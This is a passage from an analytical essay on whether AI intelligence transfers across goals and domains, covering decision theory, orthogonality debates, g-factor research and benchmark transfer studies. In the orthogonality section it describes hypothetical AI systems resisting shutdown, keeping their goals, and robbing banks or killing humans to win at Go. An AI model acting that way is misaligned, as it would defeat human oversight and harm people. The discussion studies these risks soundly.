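The argument about learning speed assumes that an agent which learns one thing quickly can learn everything quickly. *On the Measure of Intelligence* argues that no learner is like this, because learning from data requires assumptions about the world, and these suit some tasks better than others. In its best example, only the goal changes. People who see a few points on a flat map can very efficiently find a nearly shortest route through them. When they have to find the longest route instead, they do worse than a very simple computer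 rule based on going to the farthest point, even though the new problem is just as easy to state. People could get round the difficulty by writing a computer program, so the example shows a limit on what they can do unaided more than on what they can eventually achieve.

Learning speed is also hard to measure separately from aptitude for particular tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises this problem for ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzle tests meant to be easy for people and hard to solve by memorisation. A high score might show a talent for that class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

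People learn some kinds of skill faster than others. Lise and Postel-Vinay (2017), in *Multidimensional Skills, Sorting, and Human Capital Accumulation*, estimated from American career histories that workers gain manual skills quickly on the job and lose them fairly quickly when they don't use them. Cognitive skills change much more slowly, and interpersonal skills hardly change over a lifetime. The effort an AI system needs to learn each kind of skill could be quite different, and the paper's model gives no way to work it out.

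### Where goals differ from employers

We can compare what a worker earns at two firms because both pay in money, but paperclips and digits of π have no common unit. The numbers in the example therefore make sense only as shares of the best possible result for each goal, for instance 92% and 44% if that result is 10. Economists can also survey jobs to find out which skills they need, but nobody can survey the final goals that future AI systems might have, so any estimate of their λs is a guess.

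Workers often change employers, but an agent would seldom change its final goal, and Bostrom lists keeping one's goals intact as a convergent instrumental goal. The loss formula is therefore usually better read as a comparison between two agents with the same skills and different goals. An extra unit of planning skill is worth 0.9 to the agent that wants theorems and 0.3 to the one that wants punctual buses. Both have some reason to want it, as instrumental convergence predicts. But the bus agent gains 0.7 from an extra unit of local knowledge, so if both took equal effort to acquire, it would study the city first. The formula can still sometimes describe one agent changing goals, since an agent can change its instrumental goals often and people can give an AI system a new task.

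The result about thick markets needs a similar adjustment. Displaced workers can look for a firm that suits their skills. An agent doesn't choose its final goal for that reason, but it can choose between plans, so having many ways to reach a goal helps it in roughly the way that having many employers helps a worker. Suppose the bus agent finds a way to improve punctuality by designing better timetables, which depends mostly on planning and has a λ of 0.8. If the new plan is otherwise as good as the old one, the agent will achieve 8.4 instead of 4.4 without learning anything more about the city.

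A more serious problem is that the model adds the skills together, so enough of one makes up for a lack of the other. An agent with a planning skill of 10 and no knowledge of the city would still score 3 on the bus goal, even though it might not be able to run a single bus. If the model multiplied the skills instead, the agent would score zero. Shortfalls seem to matter a great deal for people. Lise and Postel-Vinay estimate that employing someone with too little cognitive skill for the job costs several orders of magnitude more than employing someone with too much.

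Lazear (2003) used a different rule in *Entrepreneurship* for people who start businesses. They have to be competent at many things, so he made their income depend on the weaker of their two skills. By that rule, the agent with 10 in planning and 2 in local knowledge would do no better than one with 2 in both, and more planning skill would not help it until it learned more about the city.

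## Why better judgement helps with most goals, and when it does not

We can only guess how much prediction or planning would help with an unknown goal, but some results in decision theory hold for all goals. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, whatever outcomes an agent values, free information never lowers its expected utility, which is the average value it puts on the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions of the argument in an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by the statistician Leonard Savage.

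Good was responding to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who asked why it should be better to bet on the basis of more evidence. Someone who knows only that a horse will have a champion jockey can work out a probability that it will win, and that probability may be exactly right given what they know. Good replied that the extra evidence might lead to a better choice and, if getting it uses no resources, can't be expected to lead to a worse one.

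### Free information

Suppose a dispatcher must send a lorry along either a north road or a south road tomorrow. A flood will block one of them, and each is equally likely to be blocked. The dispatcher gets 1 if the lorry arrives and 0 if it doesn't. With no forecast, either road has an expected value of 0.5. Following a forecast that is right 80% of the time, whichever road is clear, raises this to 0.8.

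Good's proof rests on an inequality:

Σ P(e) × max EU(a | e) ≥ max Σ P(e) × EU(a | e)

Here e is something the agent might observe, P(e) is its probability, and EU(a | e) is the expected utility of an act a once the agent observes e. On the left, the agent looks first, then takes the best act given what it saw. On the right, it chooses one act whatever e turns out to be. An agent that looks can always ignore what it sees, so the left side can't be smaller. Ahmed and Salow compare this to taxation in *Don't Look Now*. A government that wants the highest total income will do at least as well by giving each American state its own best tax regime as by imposing a single regime on the whole country.

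The left side is larger only if the observation could change what the agent does. Otherwise, as Torsell explains, the two sides are equal. The result also holds only in expectation. The 80% forecast is wrong one day in five, and on some of those days the dispatcher would have done better by tossing a coin.

### Comparing two sources of information

Good compared having some information with having none. To compare a good predictor with a better one, we need a way to rank two sources of information. The statistician David Blackwell gave one in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). He counted one source as more informative than another if an agent could do at least as well with it in every decision problem. He then looked for a test that doesn't involve checking every decision problem, and proved that his test worked when there are only two possible states of the world. He settled the general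 case two years later.

One source of information is at least as good as another for every decision problem exactly when the second is a garbled version of the first, meaning that someone could produce the second by adding random noise to the first's readings. This is Blackwell's theorem, which QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* sets out in full.

Suppose a second forecast is right only 60% of the time. Anyone with the 80% forecast can imitate the second one by rolling a die and reversing the forecast on a one or a two. The result is right with probability 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6. So a dispatcher with the 80% forecast and a die can do anything that a dispatcher with the 60% forecast can do. A dispatcher with the 60% forecast can't imitate the 80% forecast this way, because adding randomness doesn't add information about the outcome.

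This proves the easy half of the theorem. The hard half is that if one source is better for every decision problem, the other must be a garbled version of it. *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem* establishes a slightly stronger result, in which the available actions and the agent's initial beliefs stay fixed and only its utility function varies. That is almost exactly what transfer across goals means, since the agent and its situation stay the same while its goals change.

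The table shows what the two forecasts are worth to four agents. The saboteur also chooses a road for the lorry, but gets 1 if it fails to arrive. The cautious dispatcher has the same goal as the ordinary one but can send the load by train instead, which is worth 0.7 whatever the weather. The clerk gets 1 whatever happens.

| Agent | No forecast | 60% forecast | 80% forecast | Gain from the better forecast |
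|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Saboteur | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Cautious dispatcher | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Clerk | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The dispatcher and the saboteur gain equally from the better forecast, even though they want opposite things. The 60% forecast is useless to the cautious dispatcher because the train is still the better choice whatever it predicts. The 80% forecast is accurate enough to make the road worth risking, but the gain is only 0.1. The better forecast makes none of the four worse off, as Blackwell's theorem guarantees. But if switching from the 60% forecast to the 80% one reduced each one's payoff by 0.15, only the dispatcher and the saboteur would still benefit from switching.

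So the theorem supports a weaker claim than instrumental convergence needs. It shows that better information is never worse for any goal, but it may still be worth very little for most of them. Whether agents would pursue it depends on the resources needed to get it and on what else they could do.

For many pairs of sources, neither is better for every decision. Suppose a river gauge sounds an alarm on half of the days when the north road is going to flood, and never on other days. An alarm proves that the south road is clear. Without an alarm, the chance that the north road is clear is two-thirds. With the gauge, the ordinary dispatcher would get 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.75, which is worse than the 0.8 from the forecast. But if the train is worth 0.9, the forecast can't improve on it, because following the forecast is worth only 0.8. With the gauge, the dispatcher can use the south road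 when the alarm sounds and the train otherwise, for a total of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.925.

Which source is better therefore depends on the agent's goal, because the goal determines how much each option is worth to it. An AI system that became better at one kind of prediction by becoming worse at another would do better at some goals and worse at others, like a dispatcher who swapped the forecast for the gauge. The case for transfer across goals is strongest for improvements that leave the system's old abilities intact.

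In Blackwell's theorem, "every decision problem" means only the problems whose outcome depends on the same unknown facts, in this case which road will be clear. So the theorem doesn't imply that someone who is good at predicting floods will be good at predicting anything else.

### Costs, advice and useless knowledge

Real information is rarely free. Ahmed and Salow point out that information is "free" only if getting it takes no money or time and means missing no opportunities, so Good's theorem is no reason to have every accountant check your tax return, or to read everything on a subject before writing about it. Thinking is rarely free either, for the same reasons. If a dispatcher needed an extra hour to work out the 80% forecast, and leaving an hour later reduced the value of the trip by 0.25, the 60% forecast would be better.

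The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*, gives the extreme case of an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Improving its own mind first would only delay the delivery.

Bostrom himself adds several qualifications to the claim that agents will want cognitive enhancement. Knowledge and processing power take time and effort to acquire and may take many resources to maintain, so an agent might prefer to have less of both. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may also have little use for its own intelligence. Suppose an expert tells the dispatcher for free which road will be clear, is right 90% of the time, and makes mistakes unrelated to those of the 80% forecast. When the two disagree, the expert is still right about 69% of the time. The dispatcher should therefore always follow the expert,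 and the forecast, which was worth 0.3 to a dispatcher with no other information, adds nothing.

The expert has to be trustworthy as well as knowledgeable, though, and an agent may need some intelligence to judge either quality. An AI system with strange goals might also have trouble finding experts willing to help it.

Bostrom gives the sea squirt as an example of an agent with little further use for intelligence. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. Once it has settled, it has few decisions left that a brain could improve.

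He makes the related point that more rationality is useful only where it would change what happens. If an agent's degrees of belief break the rules of probability, a clever bookmaker can offer it a set of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. Philosophers often use this to argue that rational beliefs must obey those rules. But an agent that expects to meet no such bookmakers, or that refuses to bet, loses little by being slightly inconsistent and saves the effort of checking.

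These exceptions mostly concern small improvements and modest goals. Bostrom describes the opposite case, an agent with fairly unbounded goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence, which might let it shape the whole future. He expects such an agent to value cognitive enhancement very highly, so drawbacks that would deter the milk-fetching AI would hardly matter to it.

### Other people who know what the agent knows

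Information can also do harm by changing how other people behave. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), by the economist Jack Hirshleifer, analyses one such harm, now called the Hirshleifer effect. Suppose a flood will ruin the harvest of one of two farmers, each equally likely to be the victim. Each harvest is worth 100. Both farmers would rather have 50 for certain than an even chance of 100 or nothing, so they would both agree to split whatever survives. But if a public forecast reveals the victim before they sign an agreement, the lucky farmer will refuse. Before the forecast is made, both farmers would therefore prefer not to have it, even though it is free and perfectly accurate.

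Hirshleifer asked how much a community should pay to have everyone learn at the same moment which future will come about. His answer, quoted in the blog post *social value of homo economicus* (2009), was "NONE". The post's author thinks this contradicts common sense and experience. But Hirshleifer's conclusion depends on people being able to use the news only to trade with each other. Farmers who could dig a ditch or harvest early might well want a forecast. In the economic model in *The Two Faces of Information*, public information helps people protect themselves against shocks but makes it harder for them to insure each other. Which effect is larger depends on the conditions.

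The farmers' agreement can also collapse if only one of them gets the forecast and the other knows it. A farmer who has seen the forecast and still wants to share is presumably the one about to be flooded, so the other will refuse. If the forecast is a secret, the farmer who has it can sign when it is bad and decline when it is good.

Similarly, *Information geometry of noncooperative games* (2013) notes that in games where moving first is an advantage, seeing the first player's move hurts the second player. Suppose two lorries approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends. If the second driver can see that the first is already on the bridge, the second driver has to wait. If the first driver knew that the second couldn't see the bridge, driving onto it would be a much riskier way to make the second driver wait.

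Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, argues that such examples compare two different games, and that the proper comparison puts both situations inside one larger game. He proves that in that game, a player whose information improves while everyone else's stays the same can't end up worse off. So the driver's problem seems to come more from the other driver knowing what they can see than from seeing it. This suggests that knowing more is less likely to hurt an agent that can hide what it knows. The exception still applies to an agent whose knowledge is obvious to everyone it deals with.

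### Agents that others can predict

Good's proof assumes that looking at new evidence doesn't change anything that determines whether the agent's choice succeeds. That assumption can fail if others can read or predict the agent's mind. Bostrom also mentions that the formal models in which information never has negative value assume that agents are not transparent to one another.

Gallow describes a case he calls "Pay for Ignorance". An AI wants only paperclips. Yesterday, people who had analysed its program predicted whether it would give them one paperclip at the end of a two-stage game. If they predicted it would, they put 100 paperclips aside for it. Their predictions are never wrong, and the AI knows all of this. At the first stage, it can pay them 90 paperclips to keep the prediction secret. If it doesn't pay, they tell it what they predicted. At the second stage, it decides whether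 to give them the single paperclip.

Gallow supposes that the AI follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that the agent would be gladdest to learn it had chosen. If the AI doesn't know the prediction, it would be gladdest to learn that it gives up the paperclip, since that would mean it gets 100 and finishes with 99, while refusing would mean it gets nothing. Once it knows the prediction, its choice can't affect whether it gets the 100, and giving one up would only leave it with one fewer, so it refuses. The people who analysed its program will have foreseen this, so it finishes with nothing.

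An AI that expects all this will give up 90 paperclips at the first stage to avoid learning the prediction. It then gives up 1 at the second stage, receives the 100, and finishes with 9. This is what Gallow calls a sophisticated agent, one that works out what its later self will do and plans around it. A resolute agent chooses the best overall plan at the start and sticks to it. It keeps its 90 paperclips, learns the prediction, still hands over the 1 paperclip, receives the 100, and finishes with 99. A sophisticated agent could do just as well if it could bind itself in advance, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast.

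So the information harms only an agent that others can predict and that can't commit to a plan. Gallow uses the case to explain the difference between sophisticated and resolute choice, and doesn't claim that a real AI would face anything like it. One reader objected in a comment on the draft that such puzzles are irrelevant to instrumental convergence. Predictors that are 100% accurate are far-fetched, but developers can run copies of an AI system to find out how it will behave, so predictability is a more realistic problem for AI systems than for people.

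Some agents prefer not to know certain things. Someone who has recorded a football match may try hard to avoid learning the score, and Bostrom's exceptions include final goals that involve being ignorant of certain facts. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which covers only information that has no downside for the agent, because an agent that dislikes knowing something counts learning it as a downside. But it makes the theorem less useful for predicting what an unknown agent will do, since we can't tell what that agent will count as a downside.

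### Agents that reason differently

Ahmed and Salow give two cases in which looking seems to be a mistake even though it is free. In one, you can glance at a clock with no markings and a single hand, which can point to any of 60 positions. If the hand is at 53, a glance tells you only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. You can bet that the hand is at an odd number or that it is at an even number. Each bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. Before looking, you think each bet has a 50% chance of winning, so you buy neither. After looking, you think an even number is twice as likely as an odd one, because two of the three remaining positions are even, so you bet on even and lose. Wherever the hand is, a glance leads you to buy the losing bet, so looking is certain to cost you 60 cents.

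The example only works if you can't tell exactly what you learned from your glance. Otherwise you could reason that 53 is the only position that leaves those three possibilities open. Ahmed and Salow accept that philosophers disagree about whether perception is like this, but say their argument only requires that it could be. Their other case involves people who dislike risk in a way that violates expected utility theory. Many people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, but also prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Such a person may have reason to avoid free information about how the draw will turn out, because it could lead them to take an option they now reject.

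Ahmed and Salow propose a more modest principle to replace Good's: a rational agent will make its action depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so freely. The agent doesn't have to learn the answer. For example, someone betting on a coin could program a computer to choose heads or tails according to what the coin is made of, without finding out themselves. The agent can still choose the same action whatever the answer is, so this ability can't make its best available option worse. This principle arguably better explains why intelligence is useful for so many goals. Someone who can fit their actions to the facts can do so in pursuit of any goal, and learning the facts is usually the easiest way to do it.

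### Information and the rest of intelligence

Good and Blackwell both assume an agent that already reasons perfectly. It knows all its options, correctly judges how reliable each source is, and never errs in working out which act is best. Real agents need intelligence to do all of these things, and better information doesn't guarantee any of them.

Suppose the cautious dispatcher, with a train worth 0.7, gets the 60% forecast but believes it is right 80% of the time. This dispatcher will give up the train, follow the forecast and get 0.6 on average, 0.1 less than with no forecast. A dispatcher who mistakes the 80% forecast for a 60% one will stay with the train and gain nothing from the forecast. Even free information can harm an agent that misjudges its sources, and such an agent may gain more from judging them better than from finding new ones.

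Planning can also help by producing new options. A dispatcher who thinks of sending the load by barge, at an expected value of 0.9, does better than one who has only the roads and the 80% forecast. As noted earlier, gaining options without giving anything up can't worsen the best result an agent can reach, because the agent can ignore a new option just as it can ignore an observation in Good's proof. The exceptions are also similar to those for Good's proof. Gallow points out that a longer list of options takes longer to consider, and that having more options than other people can cause resentment and competition.

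These arguments make a fairly strong case that prediction and planning transfer across goals, at least in the sense that getting better at them would hinder few goals. They don't show that the benefit is large for most goals, which is what a high skill weight on planning would mean.

### General and instrumental intelligence

All of this treats intelligence as a tool for achieving goals that the agent already has. Some philosophers think that arguments about dangerous AI depend on switching from this idea of intelligence to a wider one. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument with two premises:

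1. People could realistically build superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

The argument concludes from these premises that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence. Müller and Cannon think each premise is true on some reading of "intelligence", but that the readings differ. Premise 1 is about general intelligence, which is human intelligence but more of it. Premise 2 is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

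Müller and Cannon then try to use one meaning of intelligence throughout. If intelligence is general in both premises, they see no reason to expect it to be compatible with every goal. A person brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could think about this goal and give it up, so a far more intelligent being should be able to do so too. If intelligence is instrumental in both premises, they accept that AI could do serious damage if people design or use it badly, but doubt that it would threaten humanity's existence. Game-playing programs are already superhuman at chess and Go, but they process no information about the world beyond the board. To threaten humanity's existence, such a program would have to consider facts outside the game, such as that it can't win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon call this widening the frame. They compare instrumental intelligence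 to a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow orders, and general intelligence to a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war.

Müller and Cannon's best illustration is a list of thoughts that a superintelligent Go player might have. People who worry about AI say the player could work out that it should rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. But they seem to assume it couldn't work out that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Müller and Cannon think this distinction is arbitrary.

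The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He denies that there are two kinds of intelligence, because he can't think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal. He agrees that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its final goal, but argues that it would judge any other goal by its present one. If an AI with the goal of making paperclips considered caring about ecosystems instead, it would choose whichever option led to more paperclips, which would usually mean keeping its goal.

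There are exceptions. Häggström imagines a paperclip-maximiser facing a more powerful AI that can read its source code. The powerful AI threatens to destroy the paperclip-maximiser, and every paperclip it comes across, unless the paperclip-maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. If it agrees, the powerful AI will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip-maximiser changes its goal because doing so will result in more paperclips.

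In discussing the Go player's thoughts, Häggström distinguishes considering a claim from concluding that it is true. A superintelligent AI could consider any claim that people can. It wouldn't conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false, and intelligence helps to avoid false beliefs as well as to reach true ones. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then the claim that keeping promises is better, other things being equal, is also false, and the AI's intelligence would lead it to reject that claim too.

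Häggström acknowledges that this reply depends on there being no objective moral standard that would move any sufficiently intelligent agent. For such a standard to exist, there would have to be moral truths, an intelligent agent would have to be able to discover them, and discovering them would have to motivate it to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold but can't rule it out, and he admits that his defence of stable final goals is somewhat circular because it assumes such goals are possible. He concludes that the possibility of such a standard lowers the risk without removing it.

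Häggström's account also works best for an AI with one clear final goal. He suggests that people change their goals partly because they are confused about what they want, and wonders whether they have final goals at all. A similarly confused AI might also change its goals on reflection, with no need for moral truths. Müller and Cannon's sand-counter would then be a better model for it than the paperclip-maximiser.

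The dispute matters more to the wider argument about risk than to whether intelligence transfers across goals. If an AI gave up Go for ecosystem preservation, its skill at prediction and planning would help with its new goal too. But such changes would affect how many kinds of goal intelligent agents actually have. If reflection led them all to the same moral goals, it would hardly matter that their intelligence could have served other goals.

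Müller and Cannon's point about frames is harder to answer with the reply from intelligence. The claim that cognitive capability helps with nearly every goal is easiest to defend when intelligence is purely instrumental, and a Go program has plenty of instrumental intelligence within its game. But the next step in the reply requires an agent that can recognise when power supplies, bank accounts and other people are relevant to its goal, and deal with them competently. Häggström can assume this ability because he defines superintelligent AI as having every cognitive ability that people have.

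## Whether ability in one domain carries over to others

A Go program that beats every human player but can do nothing else has a skill that doesn't transfer to other domains. The reply from intelligence depends on an agent whose ability in one domain comes with ability in most others. A well-known theorem seems to show that no such agent could exist.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

According to the no-free-lunch theorem, no search method beats any other when we average over all possible problems. Suppose an oil company has four drilling sites in a row, each of which either has oil or doesn't, so there are 16 possible maps. The company strikes oil at the first site and has to decide whether to drill next at the second site or the fourth. Of the eight maps with oil at the first site, four have oil at the second and four have oil at the fourth, so if every map is equally likely, the company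 has the same chance of finding oil at either.

Drilling next door seems sensible because we know oil comes in fields. If oil always lies in one unbroken stretch, only four maps have oil at the first site. Three of those also have oil at the second site, and one has it at the fourth, so drilling next door now finds oil 75% of the time and drilling at the far end finds it 25% of the time.

The theorem is correct, but its average includes every conceivable world, and in many of them experience is useless or misleading. The pseudonymous writer tailcalled (2022) illustrates this with an arithmetic test in *Instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence possible*. Working out the right answers does well on an ordinary test but terribly on one that takes off a point for each right answer. Over all possible tests, the two kinds cancel out, but in real life, situations that reward correct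 arithmetic are much more common than ones that punish it.

The theorem allows for general intelligence, but it implies that a generally intelligent agent has to rely on regularities in its world. A regularity in one domain may be no use in another. Knowing that oil comes in fields, for example, won't help anyone play chess. A skill can transfer between domains only if they have something in common.

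### Shared subgoals

On tailcalled's account, plans for many different goals share subtasks, such as arithmetic, recognising objects and earning money. If every goal needed its own unique algorithm, general intelligence would not exist in any meaningful sense. Shared subtasks also explain instrumental convergence, because power and resources are useful for many goals only if many plans have steps in common.

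The reply from intelligence predicts that agents will converge on seeking intelligence because it is general, and tailcalled explains that generality by appealing to instrumental convergence. This would be circular only if our sole evidence for general intelligence were that agents would want it, and our sole evidence that they would want it were that it is general. The reply uses "instrumental convergence" for a prediction about what agents will pursue, while tailcalled uses it more broadly, for the fact that different problems share subtasks. Shared subtasks could explain both why intelligence is general and why agents would seek it, and we can look for them without assuming either.

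The argument makes the strength of the reply depend on how much different problems overlap. In a comment on the post, Logan Zoellner offered Go and factoring large numbers as two tasks with no subgoals in common. Zoellner thinks general intelligence is possible because our universe is fairly simple, so a method that favours simple patterns will do better than chance at both tasks. tailcalled replied that people use quite different algorithms for the two tasks, as the shared-subtasks account would predict, and that the tasks share a need for computing power.

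That shared need gives many kinds of agent a reason to want computers, which supports the last steps of the reply. But it doesn't support premise 2, the claim that cognitive capability carries over between domains and settings, because it doesn't suggest that a good Go program would be any use at factoring.

Zoellner's and tailcalled's explanations also imply different kinds of generality. If generality comes from shared subtasks, skill should carry over between two domains to the extent that they require the same steps. If it comes from simplicity, one method of learning could succeed in many domains even if nothing learned in one was useful in the next.

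### Correlation and training in people

People seem to have the second kind of generality more than the first. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and later researchers found the same across many populations and kinds of test. They often summarise this pattern with a common factor, a weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the difference between people as possible. This factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

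If a single ability lay behind all these scores, we might expect exercising it on one task to improve the rest. Psychologists have tested this hundreds of times, usually by giving people weeks of exercises in working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. The typical study had only about 20 people per group, too few to detect a modest effect. In *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, Sala, Aksayli and colleagues therefore pooled earlier meta-analyses, covering 332 samples and 21,968 participants.

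The table shows how much more people given working-memory training improved than the controls, in standard deviations. On a test scaled like an IQ test, 0.30 standard deviations would be 4.5 points.

| Tasks people took after training | All studies, uncorrected | Active controls only, corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|
| Other memory tasks | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Distant tasks, such as reasoning and language | 0.12 | 0.01 |

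Active controls do another demanding activity, so they have similar reasons to expect an improvement. The correction for publication bias accounts for journals' tendency to print positive results. Using active controls and making this correction together remove about a third of the effect on memory tasks and practically all of the effect on distant tasks. The far-transfer result was also zero when Sala and colleagues added studies of chess, music and video games. Music lessons, for instance, appeared to raise children's scores by 0.19, but by only 0.03 compared with children who had done another demanding activity.

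*Working memory training in typically developing children*, a meta-analysis with 2,375 participants, found that gains were proportional to the similarity between the training task and the test. Intelligence and schoolwork hardly changed. The psychologists Thorndike and Woodworth predicted this in 1901, when they proposed that skill transfers between tasks to the extent that the tasks share features. *Cognitive Training*, a later review, considers transfer to dissimilar tasks so unlikely that it recommends working on transfer to similar tasks or on other ways to improve cognition.

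Abilities in different domains can be correlated even if training in one doesn't improve the others. A farm with good soil may grow better wheat and better apples than its neighbours, but planting more wheat there won't improve the apples. Sala and colleagues similarly explain that people who excel in several fields learn faster and process information better than most. They can become good at both chess and law, though neither skill does much for the other. In the skill-weights model, too, speed of learning was the most general skill.

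As Krakauer points out, a common factor summarizes test scores and need not correspond to one mental capacity that causes them. One rival theory holds that each test draws on many small processes, and that any two tests share some of them. Another holds that abilities help each other develop as a child grows up. The training studies count somewhat against the second theory, but they measured people straight after the training ended, so they could have missed an effect that takes years to appear.

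Evidence from humans shows that broadly capable agents exist, but it gives little reason to think that an agent could become broadly capable by getting very good at one thing.

### One factor in the scores of AI models

Krakauer ran the same kind of analysis with language models, which are AI systems trained mainly on text, as the test-takers. Nineteen models had scores on all five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. One factor explained 90% of the variation in their scores, far more than one factor explains in people.

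Part of the reason is that the models came out at different times. A 2025 model is better than a 2023 model at almost everything, so any two benchmarks will tend to rank them the same way. Krakauer estimated how fast scores on each benchmark rose and looked only at whether a model was better or worse than expected for its release date. The factor then explained 77% of the variance.

Larger studies give similar figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac found that one factor explained about 66% across 591 models. They asked whether the factor measures intelligence, meaning how readily models could learn something new, or achievement, meaning what they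 have already learned.

The research group Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for two in different categories. So a model's rank on a coding test predicts its rank on a mathematics test nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test. There are exceptions, such as one programming benchmark in Krakauer's data whose scores had a correlation of only 0.04 with scores on a hard test of general knowledge.

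The common factor may also be getting weaker. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among four models released after developers began training models to reason at length before answering. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a trend.

Epoch uses the agreement between benchmarks to produce a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The statistical model behind it gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. In its simplest form, the expected score is

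score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (index − difficulty)))

A model whose index equals the benchmark's difficulty should get half the questions right. If the difficulty is 150 and the slope is 0.1, a model with an index of 140 should get about 27% right, and one with an index of 160 about 73%. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It warns that a highly specialised model can have a low index and still be very capable in its own domain.

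The index predicts scores on ordinary benchmarks well. But it can't show whether improving a model in one domain would improve it in another, for the same reason that the correlations in people can't.

### Shared ability or broad training

Suppose three developers spend one, two and three million dollars on teaching their models law, and the same amounts on teaching them chess. If scores rise with spending, the law and chess scores will correlate perfectly, and one factor will explain all the variation. This would happen even if learning law did nothing to improve a model's chess. Removing the trend over time wouldn't solve the problem, because developers with different budgets release models in the same month.

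Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two explanations for why models get better at everything. On the "contingent" explanation, customers want models that do everything, so developers work on each ability separately. On the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. The history of AI has examples that fit each. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

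Epoch's main factor accounted for about half the variation across benchmarks, and the remaining variation contains a small piece of evidence for the contingent explanation. A much smaller second factor was associated with models that were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. These were mostly Anthropic's Claude models, hence the factor's name, "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding and computer tasks, and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product. Epoch describes this second factor as only borderline significant.

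Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual to see whether the scores still follow the common factor. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell what would be unusual for a given model. Another approach is to make every model equally familiar with a test before comparing them. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) did this by giving each model brief practice on the benchmark. Two tests of mathematical word problems had ranked the models quite differently, and the rankings were much more alike after the practice. Some of the original disagreement therefore came from differences in familiarity, not ability. Because the two tests were similar, the result provides little evidence about distant domains.

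The best way to separate the two explanations is to train a model further in one domain only and test it in others before and after. Any improvement in the other domains can't come from a developer's separate work on those abilities. Researchers can also give identical copies of a model different training, which they can't do with people.

### Training models in one domain

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 published models that were good at mathematics and found that, for most of them, the gains had not carried over to other domains. The exceptions were usually models trained by reinforcement learning. They then ran a controlled experiment on Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base model. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers to mathematics problems, and another to imitate a larger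 model's worked solutions to problems from the same set. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent.

| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
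| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved every score in the table. This seems to support the deep explanation, though the gains were very uneven: 26 points in mathematics, 11 in programming and less than 3 in medicine. The planning result is hard to interpret. Both copies improved by more than 50 points from a very low start, so the original model may have been failing partly because it didn't answer in the required form. Imitation improved mathematics almost as much, but it seriously damaged performance in programming and following instructions.

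Other experiments have found less transfer. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, compared 18 published models trained by reinforcement learning with the versions that preceded this training. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the domains the training covered and fell by 3.19 points outside them. One coding model gained about 30 points in its own domain and lost about 23 elsewhere.

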